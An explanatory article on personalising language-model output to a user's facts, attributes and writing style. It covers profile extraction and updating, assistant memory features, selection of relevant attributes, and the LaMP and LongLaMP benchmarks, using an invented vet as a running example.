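# Personalising large language model output to a user's facts, attributes and writing style

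## What it means to personalise generated text

Personalised generation uses a language model to produce text based on data about a particular user. A general-purpose model gives two users who type the same request much the same answer, in a style that is neither user's own. Personalisation tries to tailor the answer by giving the model, or the software around it, data such as the user's past emails, job title or stated preferences. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) lists emails, résumés, cover letters and social media posts among the writing tasks that call for personalisation.

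Recommendation systems also personalise, and some use language models, but they use the generated text differently. A film service may have a model summarise a viewer's tastes, then feed the summary to its recommender without showing it to anyone. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) separates such uses from direct text generation, because their success depends on whether the viewer likes the film. In personalised generation, people read the text itself, and someone has to judge whether it suits the person it is for.

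### Prompts, parameters, activations and embeddings

A language model computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The text it starts from is called the prompt. In a chat product, the prompt usually consists of a system prompt, in which the developer sets the model's general behaviour and tone, and what the user types.

The parameters are the numbers that govern this calculation, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets their values, which then stay the same from one request to the next. The activations are the intermediate results the model computes between reading the prompt and producing the next word, so they differ with every prompt. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text or a user. Embeddings are designed so that similar things have similar lists, which lets software measure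 how alike two texts are by comparing their lists.

A product can personalise text by putting user data in the prompt, training the model's parameters on it, or using it to adjust the model's activations during generation.

### The task in symbols

A model M receives a request x and user data P_u, where u marks the user, and returns a text y:

$$y = M(x, P_u)$$

In an invented example, a vet makes a one-line request, x, for an email declining a conference invitation. P_u might contain her calendar, a few hundred emails she has sent and a note of her profession. Without P_u, the model can write a good refusal, but it has to guess her reason and will probably thank the organisers warmly, even though she never does.

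Most of the difficulty sits in P_u. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *AI PERSONA*, set two versions of it side by side. In the older one, which they take from a benchmark called LaMP, P_u is a fixed set of past pairs, each of them a request together with the output that the user produced or approved:

$$P_u = \{(x_{u1}, y_{u1}), \ldots, (x_{uk}, y_{uk})\}$$

A user history stores what the user has written, while a profile describes the user. For the vet, the history would hold her old refusals word for word, while the profile might read "occupation: vet; tone: blunt". The paper's own profile is a dictionary whose fields cover demographics, personality, usage patterns and preferences, and a prompted language model revises the values as the user goes on talking to the system. A profile is short and easy to keep current, but "tone: blunt" fits many people who write different emails.

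Zhang and colleagues add further kinds of user data, such as a record of what someone has clicked on or bought, and explicit choices between two candidate answers. They also write the task out at greater length, and the longer form shows the steps:

$$\hat{y} = M(\phi_p(x, A(\phi_q(x), D_u, k)))$$

The formula works from the inside out, starting with φ_q, which turns the request into a search query. A uses that query to fetch material from the user's data, D_u, and k is an optional setting such as the number of items to fetch. φ_p joins the material to the original request, and the model M writes from the result. In the vet's case, A might fetch the calendar entry for the week of the conference and three earlier refusals. M can be the same model that everybody else uses, because all the personalising happens before it runs.

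Zhang and colleagues describe personalised text using nested sets. The outer set contains the possible replies to x whose probability P(y|x) is above some threshold, which they treat as the good ones. The inner set contains those whose mismatch with user i's preferences is below a second threshold. This inner set may be tiny, and the inner sets for two different users may not overlap at all. The picture is useful, but as a definition it is awkward because it uses probability as a measure of quality. A text to which the unpersonalised model assigns a low probability can never count as personalised, however closely it resembles the user's own writing. For example, the definition might exclude a three-line refusal with no greeting, sent in answer to a courteous invitation, even if the user would write exactly that.

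Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models*, evaluate quality, relevance and personalisation separately. Quality is whether the text is fluent and coherent, relevance is how well it fits the request, and personalisation is how well it fits the data about the user. They give the example of someone who wants help with a book review and gets a draft about how much their two-year-old likes a toy, which is personal but useless. Quality can also improve without any change in personalisation. A stronger model writes a better email for everyone, so a rater who asks only which of two drafts is better may credit personalisation with an improvement that came from the stronger model.

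### Writing as the user and writing to the user

The formula covers two tasks. One is style imitation, in which the model writes text that should pass for the user's own, and the other is response tailoring, in which the model answers the user in a way that should suit them.

Jangra and colleagues describe the first as "write like me". In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) define it as a precise task. They set aside some of an author's texts, then give the model a few of the others (five in the main experiments) and a summary of one they set aside. The model has to write the summarised text in the author's style, and the researchers compare the result with the original.

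*APM* (2026), by contrast, is about the style of a model's answers. It describes them with attributes such as terse, verbose, enthusiastic, dry, formal and colloquial, as well as "defers to the user" and "challenges user assumptions", and it doesn't imitate anyone's writing. Its title still calls this "style personalization", nearly the same phrase that Jangra and colleagues use for imitation, so the name of a method or benchmark is a poor guide to which task it addresses.

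Evidence that helps a system write as the user can mislead it when it answers the user's questions, and vice versa. A person may want short answers yet write long emails. A system that learned from the emails would then make its answers too long, and one that learned from the person's reactions to answers would make the emails too short. The vet could be the reverse case, writing curt emails but wanting a full account, with doses, when she asks about a drug interaction. Her profession should also change the answer about the drug a good deal, since she doesn't need to be told what a sedative is, but it need hardly show in an email about a conference.

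They differ as well in what a correct result would be. Imitation has an answer key, at least in principle, namely the text that the user would have written; researchers can approximate it by holding back a real one. Tailoring has no such text. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models*, define a personalised model as one that returns the most probable response given the query and the user's data,

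$$y = \operatorname{argmax}_y P(y \mid q, C_u)$$

where q is the query and C_u the data. That makes sense for an email, where the question is what this person would say next. For an answer, it leaves open whose behaviour the probability describes. What the user needs is a response that they will find useful, and a prediction of text turns into that only if the user's reactions to earlier answers are part of the data, or of the training.

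Researchers also conflate imitation and tailoring when they score results. To judge personalisation, Wang, Jiang and colleagues ask a language model which of two texts the author of some sample writings is more likely to have written. This tests imitation fairly well but not tailoring, because the vet who asks about a drug needs an answer she could not have written herself. Zhang and colleagues combine the two tasks in a single criterion, under which writing style should be "consistent with the user's preferred style or previous interactions". What a person likes to read can conflict with how that person has behaved so far.

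Finally, the mistakes affect different people. A badly tailored answer annoys the user, who can say so, but a bad imitation of the user's writing goes out under their name to someone who does not know that a model wrote it. Only the user is in a position to catch the error, and they may have asked for the draft to save time.

### Whose preferences, and where in the system

Surveys of the field classify its methods in other ways, and two of their schemes come up often.

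Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels by whose preferences the system serves. At the user level, it works from one individual's data. At the persona level, it serves a group with something in common; in one example they cite, one persona wants text that a primary school pupil could follow, and another wants text pitched at a doctoral student in the field. At the global level, it serves preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as factual correctness. They include the global level for completeness but do not regard it as personalisation proper. By the same reasoning, further training counts as personalisation only when it adapts the model to a particular user or group, so training a model on a large body of general text to improve its performance does not count.

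Personalising at a finer level takes more data from each person, and many people have left little. Zhang and colleagues note that many studies drop users with a short history before the experiment begins. The results of those studies therefore describe the people who are easiest to personalise for. Personas get around the shortage of data, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that prompts built on demographic information, such as race or gender, risk stereotype and caricature. A "vets" persona, for example, would probably match our vet's vocabulary but misrepresent her temper.

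Liu and colleagues sort personalisation methods by where in the system the adaptation happens. At the input level, software summarises the user's data, searches it or compresses it into embeddings, and combines the result with the request. At the model level, developers train parameters on user data, usually in an adapter, a small set of added parameters that leaves the model's own unchanged. At the objective level, they change the training objective to favour what the user prefers. These levels overlap in places. Training towards a new objective generally changes parameters, as model-level methods do. Liu and colleagues also class as input-level some methods that leave the prompt unchanged and alter the model's scores for possible next words.

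The two schemes classify methods by different criteria, so each method has a place in both. An adapter trained only on the vet's sent mail is user-level in one scheme and model-level in the other. A line in the prompt identifying the reader as a vet is persona-level and input-level. Neither scheme covers whether the system should write as the vet or to her, or which of her traits the text should match.

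### Facts, style and view

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes the goal of personalisation as matching one person's preferences "in terms of content and style". Content and style differ enough to need separate treatment.

Facts and attributes are statements about the user that can be true or false, such as their job, location, diet, expertise or appointments. Someone can check each one separately. They can also go out of date quickly. Zhang and colleagues list accuracy of user data as a separate criterion and give the example of a user promoted from manager to director, whose emails should carry the new title from then on.

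Writing style is how a person writes, as distinct from what they say. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from the linguists Crystal and Davy, who treat style as the language habits that mark out an individual. The linguists Biber and Conrad distinguish style from register, which is variation due to the situation, and from genre, which is variation due to the format. These can be hard to separate in the data. If the vet's emails never open with a greeting, that may be her habit, or it may be how everyone at her practice writes to colleagues. A system that has only her messages to colleagues cannot determine which, so it may wrongly leave out the greeting when she asks for a letter to someone whose dog has died.

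A style is more or less typical of someone, rather than true or false, and it shows over many sentences. One uncharacteristic comma in an email therefore matters far less than one wrong date. Style also changes more slowly than the appointments in a diary. Wang, Tripto and colleagues assume that people's everyday writing stays fairly stable, because research on changing styles has mostly dealt with novelists and public figures over long periods. This assumption is reasonable, but they do not test it.

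To study style alone, experimenters have to hold the content fixed. Wang, Tripto and colleagues do this by giving the model a summary that specifies what to say but not how to say it. Baumler and colleagues asked participants to supply the details for a personal text, such as an apology or wedding vows, including for instance where the couple met. The model wrote a draft from these details, and the participants edited it until it sounded like them. Because the content came from the participants, the researchers could treat the edits as attempts to fix the style. Outside the laboratory, no one separates content from style in this way. A person's past writing carries both in the same sentences, so a model given the vet's old refusals as examples of bluntness also receives the excuses the vet made last year.

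A writer's opinions and values are a third thing to match. They are part of a text's content but aren't facts in the ordinary sense. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), which deals with research assistants for academics, keeps separate records of a researcher's writing style and positions. The positions include the claims a researcher makes, their ethical or political commitments and the arguments they stress. The two records overlap, because the style record covers how a researcher orders and emphasises ideas, and emphasis is often the first sign of a view. *Beyond Profile* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism, that many models that imitate known figures learn biographical details or surface manner but miss the worldview. Opinions and values are harder to match than facts or style, because neither a list of facts nor a habit of phrasing determines what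 someone would say about a subject they have never written on.

An email can reflect a user's facts, attributes and writing style all at once. Suppose a vet wants to decline an invitation to speak at a conference. It clashes with a course she teaches, she objects to the sponsor, a maker of pet food, and she writes in short sentences without pleasantries. A draft that reflects all three might read: "I can't come. I'm teaching that week. I also don't speak at events that pet-food companies pay for."

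A draft could get only a fact wrong: "I can't come. I'm on call that week. I also don't speak at events that pet-food companies pay for." This sounds exactly like her and states her objection, but she isn't on call that week. The organisers can't tell, and she may miss the error too if she skims the draft, because it reads as if she wrote it.

The model might instead write, "Thank you so much for your kind invitation! Sadly I shall be teaching that week, and I must confess that I am not comfortable speaking at events funded by pet-food companies." Both reasons are correct, but nobody who knows her would believe that she wrote it. Her objection is still there, but the polite phrasing softens it. Facts, attributes and style can each fail while the other two hold, but a fault in one can still weaken another.

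The last variant is the hardest to catch: "I can't come. I'm teaching that week. Ask me again next year." She is teaching that week and the reply is in her style, so checking it against her diary and sent mail would reveal no error. But she does not want to be asked again next year, because the same company may well be paying then.

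## Storing facts about a user and choosing which to use

For an email to mention that the vet is teaching that week, the system has to record that she teaches, pick out that fact when the invitation arrives and include it when writing. The first step, extraction, turns conversations into a list of attributes. The second, selection, picks the attributes from that list that are relevant to a new request. The third, generation, uses those attributes and the request to write the text. A mistake in an early step carries through to the later ones.

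*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tested each step separately on real people's conversations with chatbots. Earlier tests had mostly relied on invented users and on language models to mark the answers. Its data cover 550 conversations from 50 users, with 5,949 human judgements on extraction, 11,919 on selection and 1,101 on the finished answers. The original users took no part, so three paid annotators who did not know them made these judgements on their behalf.

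### Extracting attributes from conversations

Zhang, Liu and August count a fact about a user as an attribute only if it is stable and applies beyond the conversation it came from. Being a Java developer and preferring bullet points both qualify. By that definition, the vet's profession is an attribute but the week of her course is not, so the week would have to come from a calendar.

The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of about a million exchanges with ChatGPT, and were grouped by internet address. Each group only approximates one person, because a household can share an address. Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, read each user's history in chunks and listed the user's attributes, with a reason and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each. Software then dropped attributes with a confidence below 0.4 and merged near-duplicates by comparing their embeddings.

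The annotators marked 1,983 attributes as making sense, doubtful or wrong. Some came from WildChat users and some from the invented users of three older benchmarks. Among those from real conversations, the annotators judged an additional 22% problematic. GPT-5.4 then sorted 1,225 doubtful or rejected attributes by what had gone wrong. In 53.9% of them, the extractor had inferred a lasting trait from narrow evidence, such as "is learning French" from one translation request. Another 20.3% lacked support in the text the annotators could see. In 16.1%, the extractor had mistaken the content of a task for information about the user. For example, after someone asked for a fictional cover letter, the extractor added five years' marketing experience to their profile.

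A writing assistant is particularly at risk of mistaking details of a task for facts about the user, because people ask it to write about others. If the vet wants help with an advertisement for a receptionist, her profile may list reception work among her skills.

The extraction prompt probably caused some of the errors, because it told the model to be exhaustive and encouraged it to infer what users had only implied. A more cautious prompt would presumably have produced fewer bad entries, but it would also have missed more good ones.

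*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on 2,500 WildChat dialogues, using lists of entries that people had checked. Precision is the share of a system's entries that are correct, recall is the share of the correct entries that it finds, and F1 combines the two into one score between 0 and 1. DeepSeek-v3.2 had the highest F1, at 0.674, followed by GPT-5.2 at 0.672. The lead means little because DeepSeek-v3.2 also served as the judge and had drafted the entries that people checked.

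Implied attributes are much harder to find than stated ones. GPT-4.1-mini found 55% of the attributes that users stated and 0.3% of those they implied. Dedicated memory software, which adds its own extraction and storage to a model, raised recall mostly by keeping nearly everything. One such system, EverMemOS, reached a recall of 0.93, but only one in twenty of its entries matched the checked list.

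Checking attributes before storing them helps. Zhang, Liu and August trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the annotators' verdicts. It caught 93% of the bad attributes, though 41% of those it flagged were fine. False alarms do little harm here, because the extractor can reword a flagged attribute before anyone deletes it. In a trial on 250 attributes, checking and rewording raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%. Some of the gain may come from weakening claims. For example, the extractor might change "is learning French" to "once asked for a French translation", which is true but of little use.

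### Keeping the profile current

Even a correct attribute can go out of date. In *AI PERSONA*, from December 2024, Wang and colleagues give a rule for revising each field of their profile after an exchange:

$$v_{ui}^{(t)} = f_\theta\left(v_{ui}^{(t-1)}, (x_t, y_t)\right)$$

Here $v_{ui}^{(t)}$ is the value of field $i$ for user $u$ after exchange $t$, in which the user asked $x_t$ and the system answered $y_t$. The updater, $f_\theta$, is a prompted language model that generates the new value from the old one and the exchange.

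Suppose the "work" field in the vet's profile holds "vet, small-animal practice, Monday to Friday". She asks for an out-of-office message and explains that she now works only Monday to Wednesday. The updater receives the old value and this exchange, and returns "vet, small-animal practice, Monday to Wednesday". It keeps the profession and the practice because nothing she wrote contradicts them.

Two months later she writes, "Tell them I can't talk on Friday, I'm operating." According to the profile, she doesn't work on Fridays. She may have changed her days again, or she may be covering for a colleague this once. Adding Friday to the profile may record a single day as a habit, while leaving the profile unchanged may preserve an outdated timetable. The exchange doesn't show which explanation is right, and the updater has little other evidence, because its inputs include neither the earlier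 conversations nor the date she announced her new days. A system that kept both statements with their dates could wait for more evidence or ask her.

Wang and colleagues tried running the update after every one, three or five sessions with simulated users, and every three sessions worked best. A language model acting as judge gave the resulting answers 7.63 for personalisation, compared with 7.35 without a profile and 7.78 with the user's true profile. The gaps are small, and simulated users are probably more consistent than real ones.

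The rule also changes a value only when the user says something, but some facts go out of date without the user saying anything. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that goes back over many conversations and rewrites what ChatGPT remembers. It can revise "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI measured a rise in long-term accuracy from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, so about a quarter of the answers still failed on the company's own test.

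The process can handle the trip because the memory includes a date, but other changes aren't recorded this way. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google paper on personalising its Gemini assistant, gives the example of Gemini suggesting an anniversary dinner with a partner whom the user has since left. Gemini may also recommend the sequel to a book that the user bought and returned the next day, because it has an accurate record of the purchase but has missed the return.

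Explicit changes cause errors too. In AlpsBench, a model reads a new dialogue and has to retain, add or modify entries. GPT-5.2 had the best F1, 0.78, but it had also written the test material, which people then checked.

### Memory and custom instructions in current assistants

Widely used assistants keep several stores of user data at once. Custom instructions are the simplest, because the user writes them. In ChatGPT they apply to every chat and can run to 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. The system doesn't have to extract them from conversations or select which to use, so it can't misread a conversation or fail to retrieve an entry. However, they also apply to requests the user didn't have in mind when writing them. If the vet writes "keep it short" with emails in mind, she may also get a short answer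 about a drug interaction.

ChatGPT's memory depends much more on the model's choices. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two versions. The older one keeps a list of separate memories, some saved at the user's request and others selected by the model as useful. The newer one continually updates a broader summary. Depending on the plan and region, it can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read and correct the summary, but it may leave out details that ChatGPT uses.

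Anthropic's Claude saves memory as separate topics during the conversation, so if a deadline moves in one chat, Claude has the new date in the next. Before August 2026 it summarised conversations after they ended, as Android Authority's *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* (2026) reported. Users can open, edit or delete each topic. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes chat search as a separate feature. When a user asks what they discussed before, Claude retrieves passages from past chats and cites them. Each project also has its own memory, which Claude doesn't use in other projects. By default Claude stores nothing about health, religion or politics, so it may lack facts that would matter to an answer.

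Gemini accepts facts and standing instructions from the user. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Remember that I don't own a car". Gemini can also draw on Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube if the user connects them. Google's *Personal Intelligence* describes this feature as a beta for eligible adults in most countries, but not in the United Kingdom, Switzerland or the European Economic Area.

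Connected apps supply facts that the user never told the assistant, and the assistant may attribute them to the wrong person. Venkatachary describes a user who buys heavy metal tickets for a brother's birthday and then gets recommendations for similar concerts. In Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, hundreds of photographs from a golf course suggest that the user loves golf, but the user goes there because of their son.

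When a system keeps facts in several stores, deleting or correcting a fact in one may leave a copy in another. Deleting a chat in ChatGPT or Claude doesn't delete a memory that the assistant saved from it. To make Gemini forget something from a connected app, Google tells users both to delete the chats that mention it and to disconnect the app, since Gemini could find it again in either. If the vet changes her working days in her profile, a system that also searches her old emails can still find the previous days.

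### Selecting what bears on the request

Most of what an assistant correctly knows about a user should not affect any given answer. To find out how much people would want it to use, Zhang, Liu and August paired 41 prompts with four users each and asked annotators whether each attribute would change the response in any way, even in tone. Each annotator answered yes for about 20% of the attributes, while five language models given the same instruction answered yes for 40% to 60%.

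The models agreed with one another more than the annotators did. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement), averaged 0.60 among the models, 0.43 among the annotators and 0.30 between the two groups. Agreement among several models therefore does not show that users would make the same selection.

The real gap may be wider, because a caption in the paper says the annotators' screen showed the models' votes, which would, if anything, have brought the two groups closer together. The researchers also removed pairings in which a model found fewer than two potentially relevant attributes, so in ordinary use people would probably want even fewer than one attribute in five.

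Measured against the majority judgement of the annotators, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best F1 of the five models. It found 84% of the relevant attributes, but only 37% of those it selected were relevant. An irrelevant attribute is at best a distraction, and it can distort a factual answer. Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?*, a summary by the same researchers, mentions a computer-themed holiday for someone who once said they were a software developer. Venkatachary calls this fault "tunnel vision" and gives the example of a trip to Australia that Gemini plans around coffee shops because the user likes them.

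The usual way to select facts is retrieval, which compares the request with each stored item and takes the most similar. Zhang, Liu and August tried two standard methods. BM25, which scores items by the words they share with the request, reached an F1 of 0.24, and comparing embeddings reached 0.38. Similarity is a poor guide to which facts matter. A request for a hotel in the last week of March has little in common with "teaches a spring course", though the course may rule out the trip. A request for a limerick about a cat closely resembles "treats cats", but that fact isn't needed to write the limerick.

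Retrieving whole conversations can also make a chatbot less helpful. When Wang and colleagues supplied similar past conversations instead of a profile, the simulated user needed an average of 2.89 exchanges to be satisfied, compared with 2.24 when the chatbot had no personal data. The old conversations sometimes led it to misread the new request.

In AlpsBench, Xiao and colleagues hid one relevant entry among 1,000 others. DeepSeek-v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash found it at least 94% of the time, compared with 21% for BM25 and 49% for embeddings. These scores only measure whether models can find a relevant entry, because the test always contains one. Zhang, Liu and August also required models to leave things out, and the models failed to do so.

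Training can make a model more selective. Zhang, Liu and August used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, rewarding it for choices that matched the annotators' majority. Before training, it treated "the user is a creative individual" as relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music. Afterwards, it reasoned that the definition would be the same for anyone. Its precision rose from 0.27 to 0.61, but its recall fell from 0.94 to 0.67, so it missed a third of the facts people wanted it to use. The paper describes a test set of only five prompts for a second model trained on the same judgements, so these gains may not carry over to other requests.

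Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAFACTOR*, select broad kinds of preference and leave the individual facts to the user history. They derived 13 such factors from past interactions. One is whether an explanation fits what the user already knows, and another is whether an answer respects their practical constraints. For each request, the model first drafts a response, y, with all 13 factors in the prompt. Software then removes one factor, f, and measures how much less probable the model now finds the same draft:

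$$\Delta_f = \max\left(0,\ \log p(y \mid \text{all factors}) - \log p(y \mid \text{all factors except } f)\right)$$

A large drop means that the draft depended on the factor. The software repeats the test on the model's own list of relevant factors, then combines the two results to decide which factors to keep. The method achieved the best score on every reported measure across four benchmarks and four models, though all the measures are automatic. Its reasoning also has a weakness, because the test identifies what the model relies on. If the model relies too much on someone's job, the method may well keep that factor.

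### Working the attributes into the answer

In the last step, Zhang, Liu and August gave the models only attributes that most annotators had judged relevant. The annotators then compared a personalised answer with a generic one, without knowing which was which. They rated their preference for each attribute from 1 to 5, where 3 was neutral and higher scores favoured the personalised answer.

The average was 3.18. In 54.6% of cases, people rated the personalised answer equal to or worse than the generic one. Personalised answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly above neutral. Those from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 scored below neutral, so personalisation made them worse.

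The same five models also acted as judges, and all of them rated the personalised answers more highly than people did:

| Judge | Average rating | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma 4 | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 | 4.02 | 0.38 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a judge put the answers in the same order as people did, and 0 would mean no relation. Llama 3.3 gave by far the highest ratings, yet its order was closest to people's. Subtracting a fixed amount from its scores would lower them, but their order would still match people's only weakly. Models that the researchers trained to predict the human ratings reached only about 0.3. The ratings are hard to predict partly because the annotators' ratings correlated at just 0.33 with one another. People want different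 things from an answer, and these annotators had to guess what a stranger would want.

The researchers suspected that the judges were rewarding answers for explicitly naming the user's attributes. A phrase such as "Given your interest in machine learning..." makes an answer look personal even if the rest of it is unchanged. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to identify the answers that named attributes, then compared their ratings with those of the other answers. Several open-weight models, whose parameters are public, rated the answers that named attributes higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 lower, and GPT-5.4 rated them 0.07 lower.

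For people, the difference was only 0.03. The paper warns that such phrases can feel robotic or intrusive, but on average its annotators didn't mind them, though some may have liked them and others disliked them. The annotators were also reading about somebody else, and might have reacted differently to remarks about their own health or job.

Models that named attributes more often in their own answers also tended to reward it more as judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This comes from just five models. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the correlation is

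$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.90$$

The two rankings therefore match closely, differing only in the order of two neighbouring models, but adding a sixth model could weaken the match considerably. If the pattern holds, a developer who has a model judge its own answers will tend to get a favourable assessment of that model's habits.

Naming a fact can still be useful. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks what to buy for underwater photography, and ChatGPT begins by listing the user's camera, housing and flashes from its memory. If one of them is wrong, the user can see why the advice won't fit. ChatGPT can also show its sources below a response, which lets the user check some of the remembered facts without the response repeating them.

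OpenAI's own figures don't show whether such answers are better. Windows Report says factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between 2025 and 2026, and adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. According to OpenAI, the recall test's prompts require the remembered fact, so the test rewards using remembered facts but can't show whether a model leaves out a fact the answer doesn't need.

When Xiao and colleagues added the memory software EverMemOS to GPT-4.1-mini, the share of answers that correctly applied facts the user had stated rose from 41% to 72%. But every memory system they tested made the model worse at separating role-play from the user's real life, and a model judge rated the answers less emotionally appropriate. When the researchers supplied the correct memories directly, the emotional score for English answers rose from 2.79 to 3.21 out of 5, so the problem seems to lie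 largely in what the memory software stored or retrieved.

All these tests concern answers written to the user. A needless mention of a personal fact would be worse in an email written as the vet, because it would be sent as her own words. For example, she would never write "As a vet who also teaches, I'm afraid I can't come" to organisers who already know what she does.

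## Putting writing samples and style descriptions in the prompt

To write an email that sounds like the vet, the model needs evidence of how she writes as well as correct facts. The simplest place to put that evidence is the prompt, because the model itself stays unchanged. A developer can paste in some of her old emails, chosen at random or by a search. The developer can also have a language model describe her style from the emails, then put the description in the prompt, with or without the emails.

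### LaMP and LongLaMP

Most comparisons of these options use one of two benchmarks. Both withhold something a real person wrote or chose, give a model that person's user history, and score how closely the model reproduces the withheld item. *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) has seven tasks. In three, the model predicts a label: which of two papers a researcher will cite, which of 15 tags a viewer will give a film, or how many stars a reviewer will give a product. In the other four, it writes a short text. *LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) adds four tasks with longer texts, which average from about 90 tokens for an email to about 300 for a review.

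| Benchmark | The model receives | It has to write |
|---|---|---|
| LaMP | A news article | The headline |
| LaMP | The abstract of a research paper | The title |
| LaMP | An email | The subject line |
| LaMP | A tweet | A version in the user's style |
| LongLaMP | An email's subject and opening | The rest of the email |
| LongLaMP | A paper's title and some key terms | The abstract |
| LongLaMP | A product description, a star rating and a summary of the user's experience | The review |
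| LongLaMP | A summary of a Reddit post | The post |

Each benchmark can test new users, who don't appear in the training data, or known users, whose older texts form the history and whose newest texts serve as the test. The email tasks use a private archive from one technology company, so many studies skip them. The other six LaMP tasks are still in use, and *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) and *Less Is Personal* (2026) both report results on them.

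For the written tasks, success means sharing words with the original. In its usual form, the ROUGE-1 score is

$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{2m}{g + r}$$

where g is the number of words in the generated text, r the number in the original, and m the number they share. ROUGE-L looks instead for the longest sequence of words that both texts have in the same order, with gaps allowed. METEOR, which LongLaMP adds, also gives credit for synonyms and for words with the same stem.

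Suppose the vet really wrote "I am teaching that week." The draft "Sadly I shall be teaching that week" shares four words with it and scores 2 × 4 / (7 + 5) = 0.67. The draft "Not free. Running a course." sounds much more like her but scores 0 because it shares no words with what she wrote. These scores measure content at least as much as style, which matters for nearly every result below.

### Choosing which samples to show

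Salemi and colleagues tested what a single sample adds. They used a small model, FlanT5-base, which they had trained on each task but not on any individual user. These are its ROUGE-1 scores for new users:

| Sample given to the model | Email subject lines | Tweets |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.379 | 0.509 |
| Random, from any user | 0.473 | 0.510 |
| Random, from the same user | 0.486 | 0.514 |
| Most similar, from the same user | 0.586 | 0.524 |

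A random email by the same user raised the subject-line score by 0.107, but a random email by anyone raised it by 0.094, so most of that gain didn't depend on whose email it was. Searching for a similar email added another 0.100, probably because old emails on the same matter have nearly the same subject line. Scores for rewriting tweets barely changed, even though this is the closest LaMP task to a pure test of style, since the model already has the content. Either a single old tweet shows little of a person's style, or word overlap doesn't measure it.

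A fuller retrieval pipeline came from Google in 2023. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Teach LLMs to Personalize*, had a model finish a document that the user had started, in these steps:

1. Software takes the first 150 characters of the new document, including its title, as the query.
2. It searches the user's past documents, either with BM25 or by comparing embeddings.
3. It ranks what it finds and keeps the top of the list, up to 2,500 characters.
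4. One model summarises the ranked texts, and another picks out important words from them.
5. The generating model receives the opening, the summary, the important words and the ranked texts, each with a label, and writes the document.

Ranking turned out to be awkward. A single embedding represents a long document poorly, so the researchers tried searching snippets of about 250 characters instead. These matched better but repeated one another. For a review that began "I really enjoyed reading the book", the search might return "I enjoy the book", "The book is fun" and "I love this book", none of which shows what this reader likes about books. Their solution was to search by snippet but rank whole documents, scoring each document d by its best snippet s:

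$$\text{score}(d, x) = \max_{s \in d}\ \text{sim}(s, x)$$

Here x is the opening of the new document and sim is the similarity between the two embeddings. The generating model then gets a complete old review, including the reasons in it.

On emails, ROUGE-1 (here out of 100) was 32.4 without any past documents, 35.6 with the most recent ones and 37.7 with those that BM25 ranked highest. A general summary of the retrieved emails did not improve the score. A summary focused on the email being written raised it to 39.3, and the important words raised it to 40.4. All these scores are inflated because the opening that the user supplied counts towards them.

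The gains also depend on training. Li and colleagues trained the summariser, the word picker and the generator, each with 11 billion parameters. They taught the summariser by showing it which old passages most resembled what the user went on to write. When they gave the same material to PaLM 2, a larger Google model not trained for the task, it scored 35.1. A developer can run the same steps with prompts alone but shouldn't expect the same gains.

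Every step of this search matches samples to the topic of the new text. BM25 counts shared words and embeddings mostly capture meaning, so if the vet wants to decline an invitation to speak at a conference, the search would probably find the email in which she accepted one, her questions about the hotel and a programme she forwarded. Her two-line refusal to a drug salesman is a much better example of how she says no, but it shares almost no words with the request.

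Searching by topic can still help with style indirectly, because emails on the same subject often go to the same kind of reader, and people write differently to a colleague than to a grieving owner. Recent texts are also a rough guide to style. Li and colleagues suggest that these texts did well because people keep much the same style, and often the same topics, over a short period.

More samples aren't always better. In tests on LongLaMP, Kumar and colleagues found that Reddit posts scored best with one old post in the prompt, while abstracts kept improving up to four samples, though each extra sample helped less. The benefit of including samples also varied widely. Llama 2's ROUGE-L on emails rose from 0.11 to 0.30, but GPT-3.5's ROUGE-1 on reviews rose only from 0.275 to 0.286. Emails probably gain so much because people reuse whole sentences and signatures in them.

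Speed can also affect the choice of retrieval method. *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models* (2023) combined a written summary of the user with retrieved items. It found that Contriever, a common embedding search, took 10 to 30 seconds per request, which was too slow for a voice assistant. On many LaMP tasks, Contriever also did not significantly outperform BM25.

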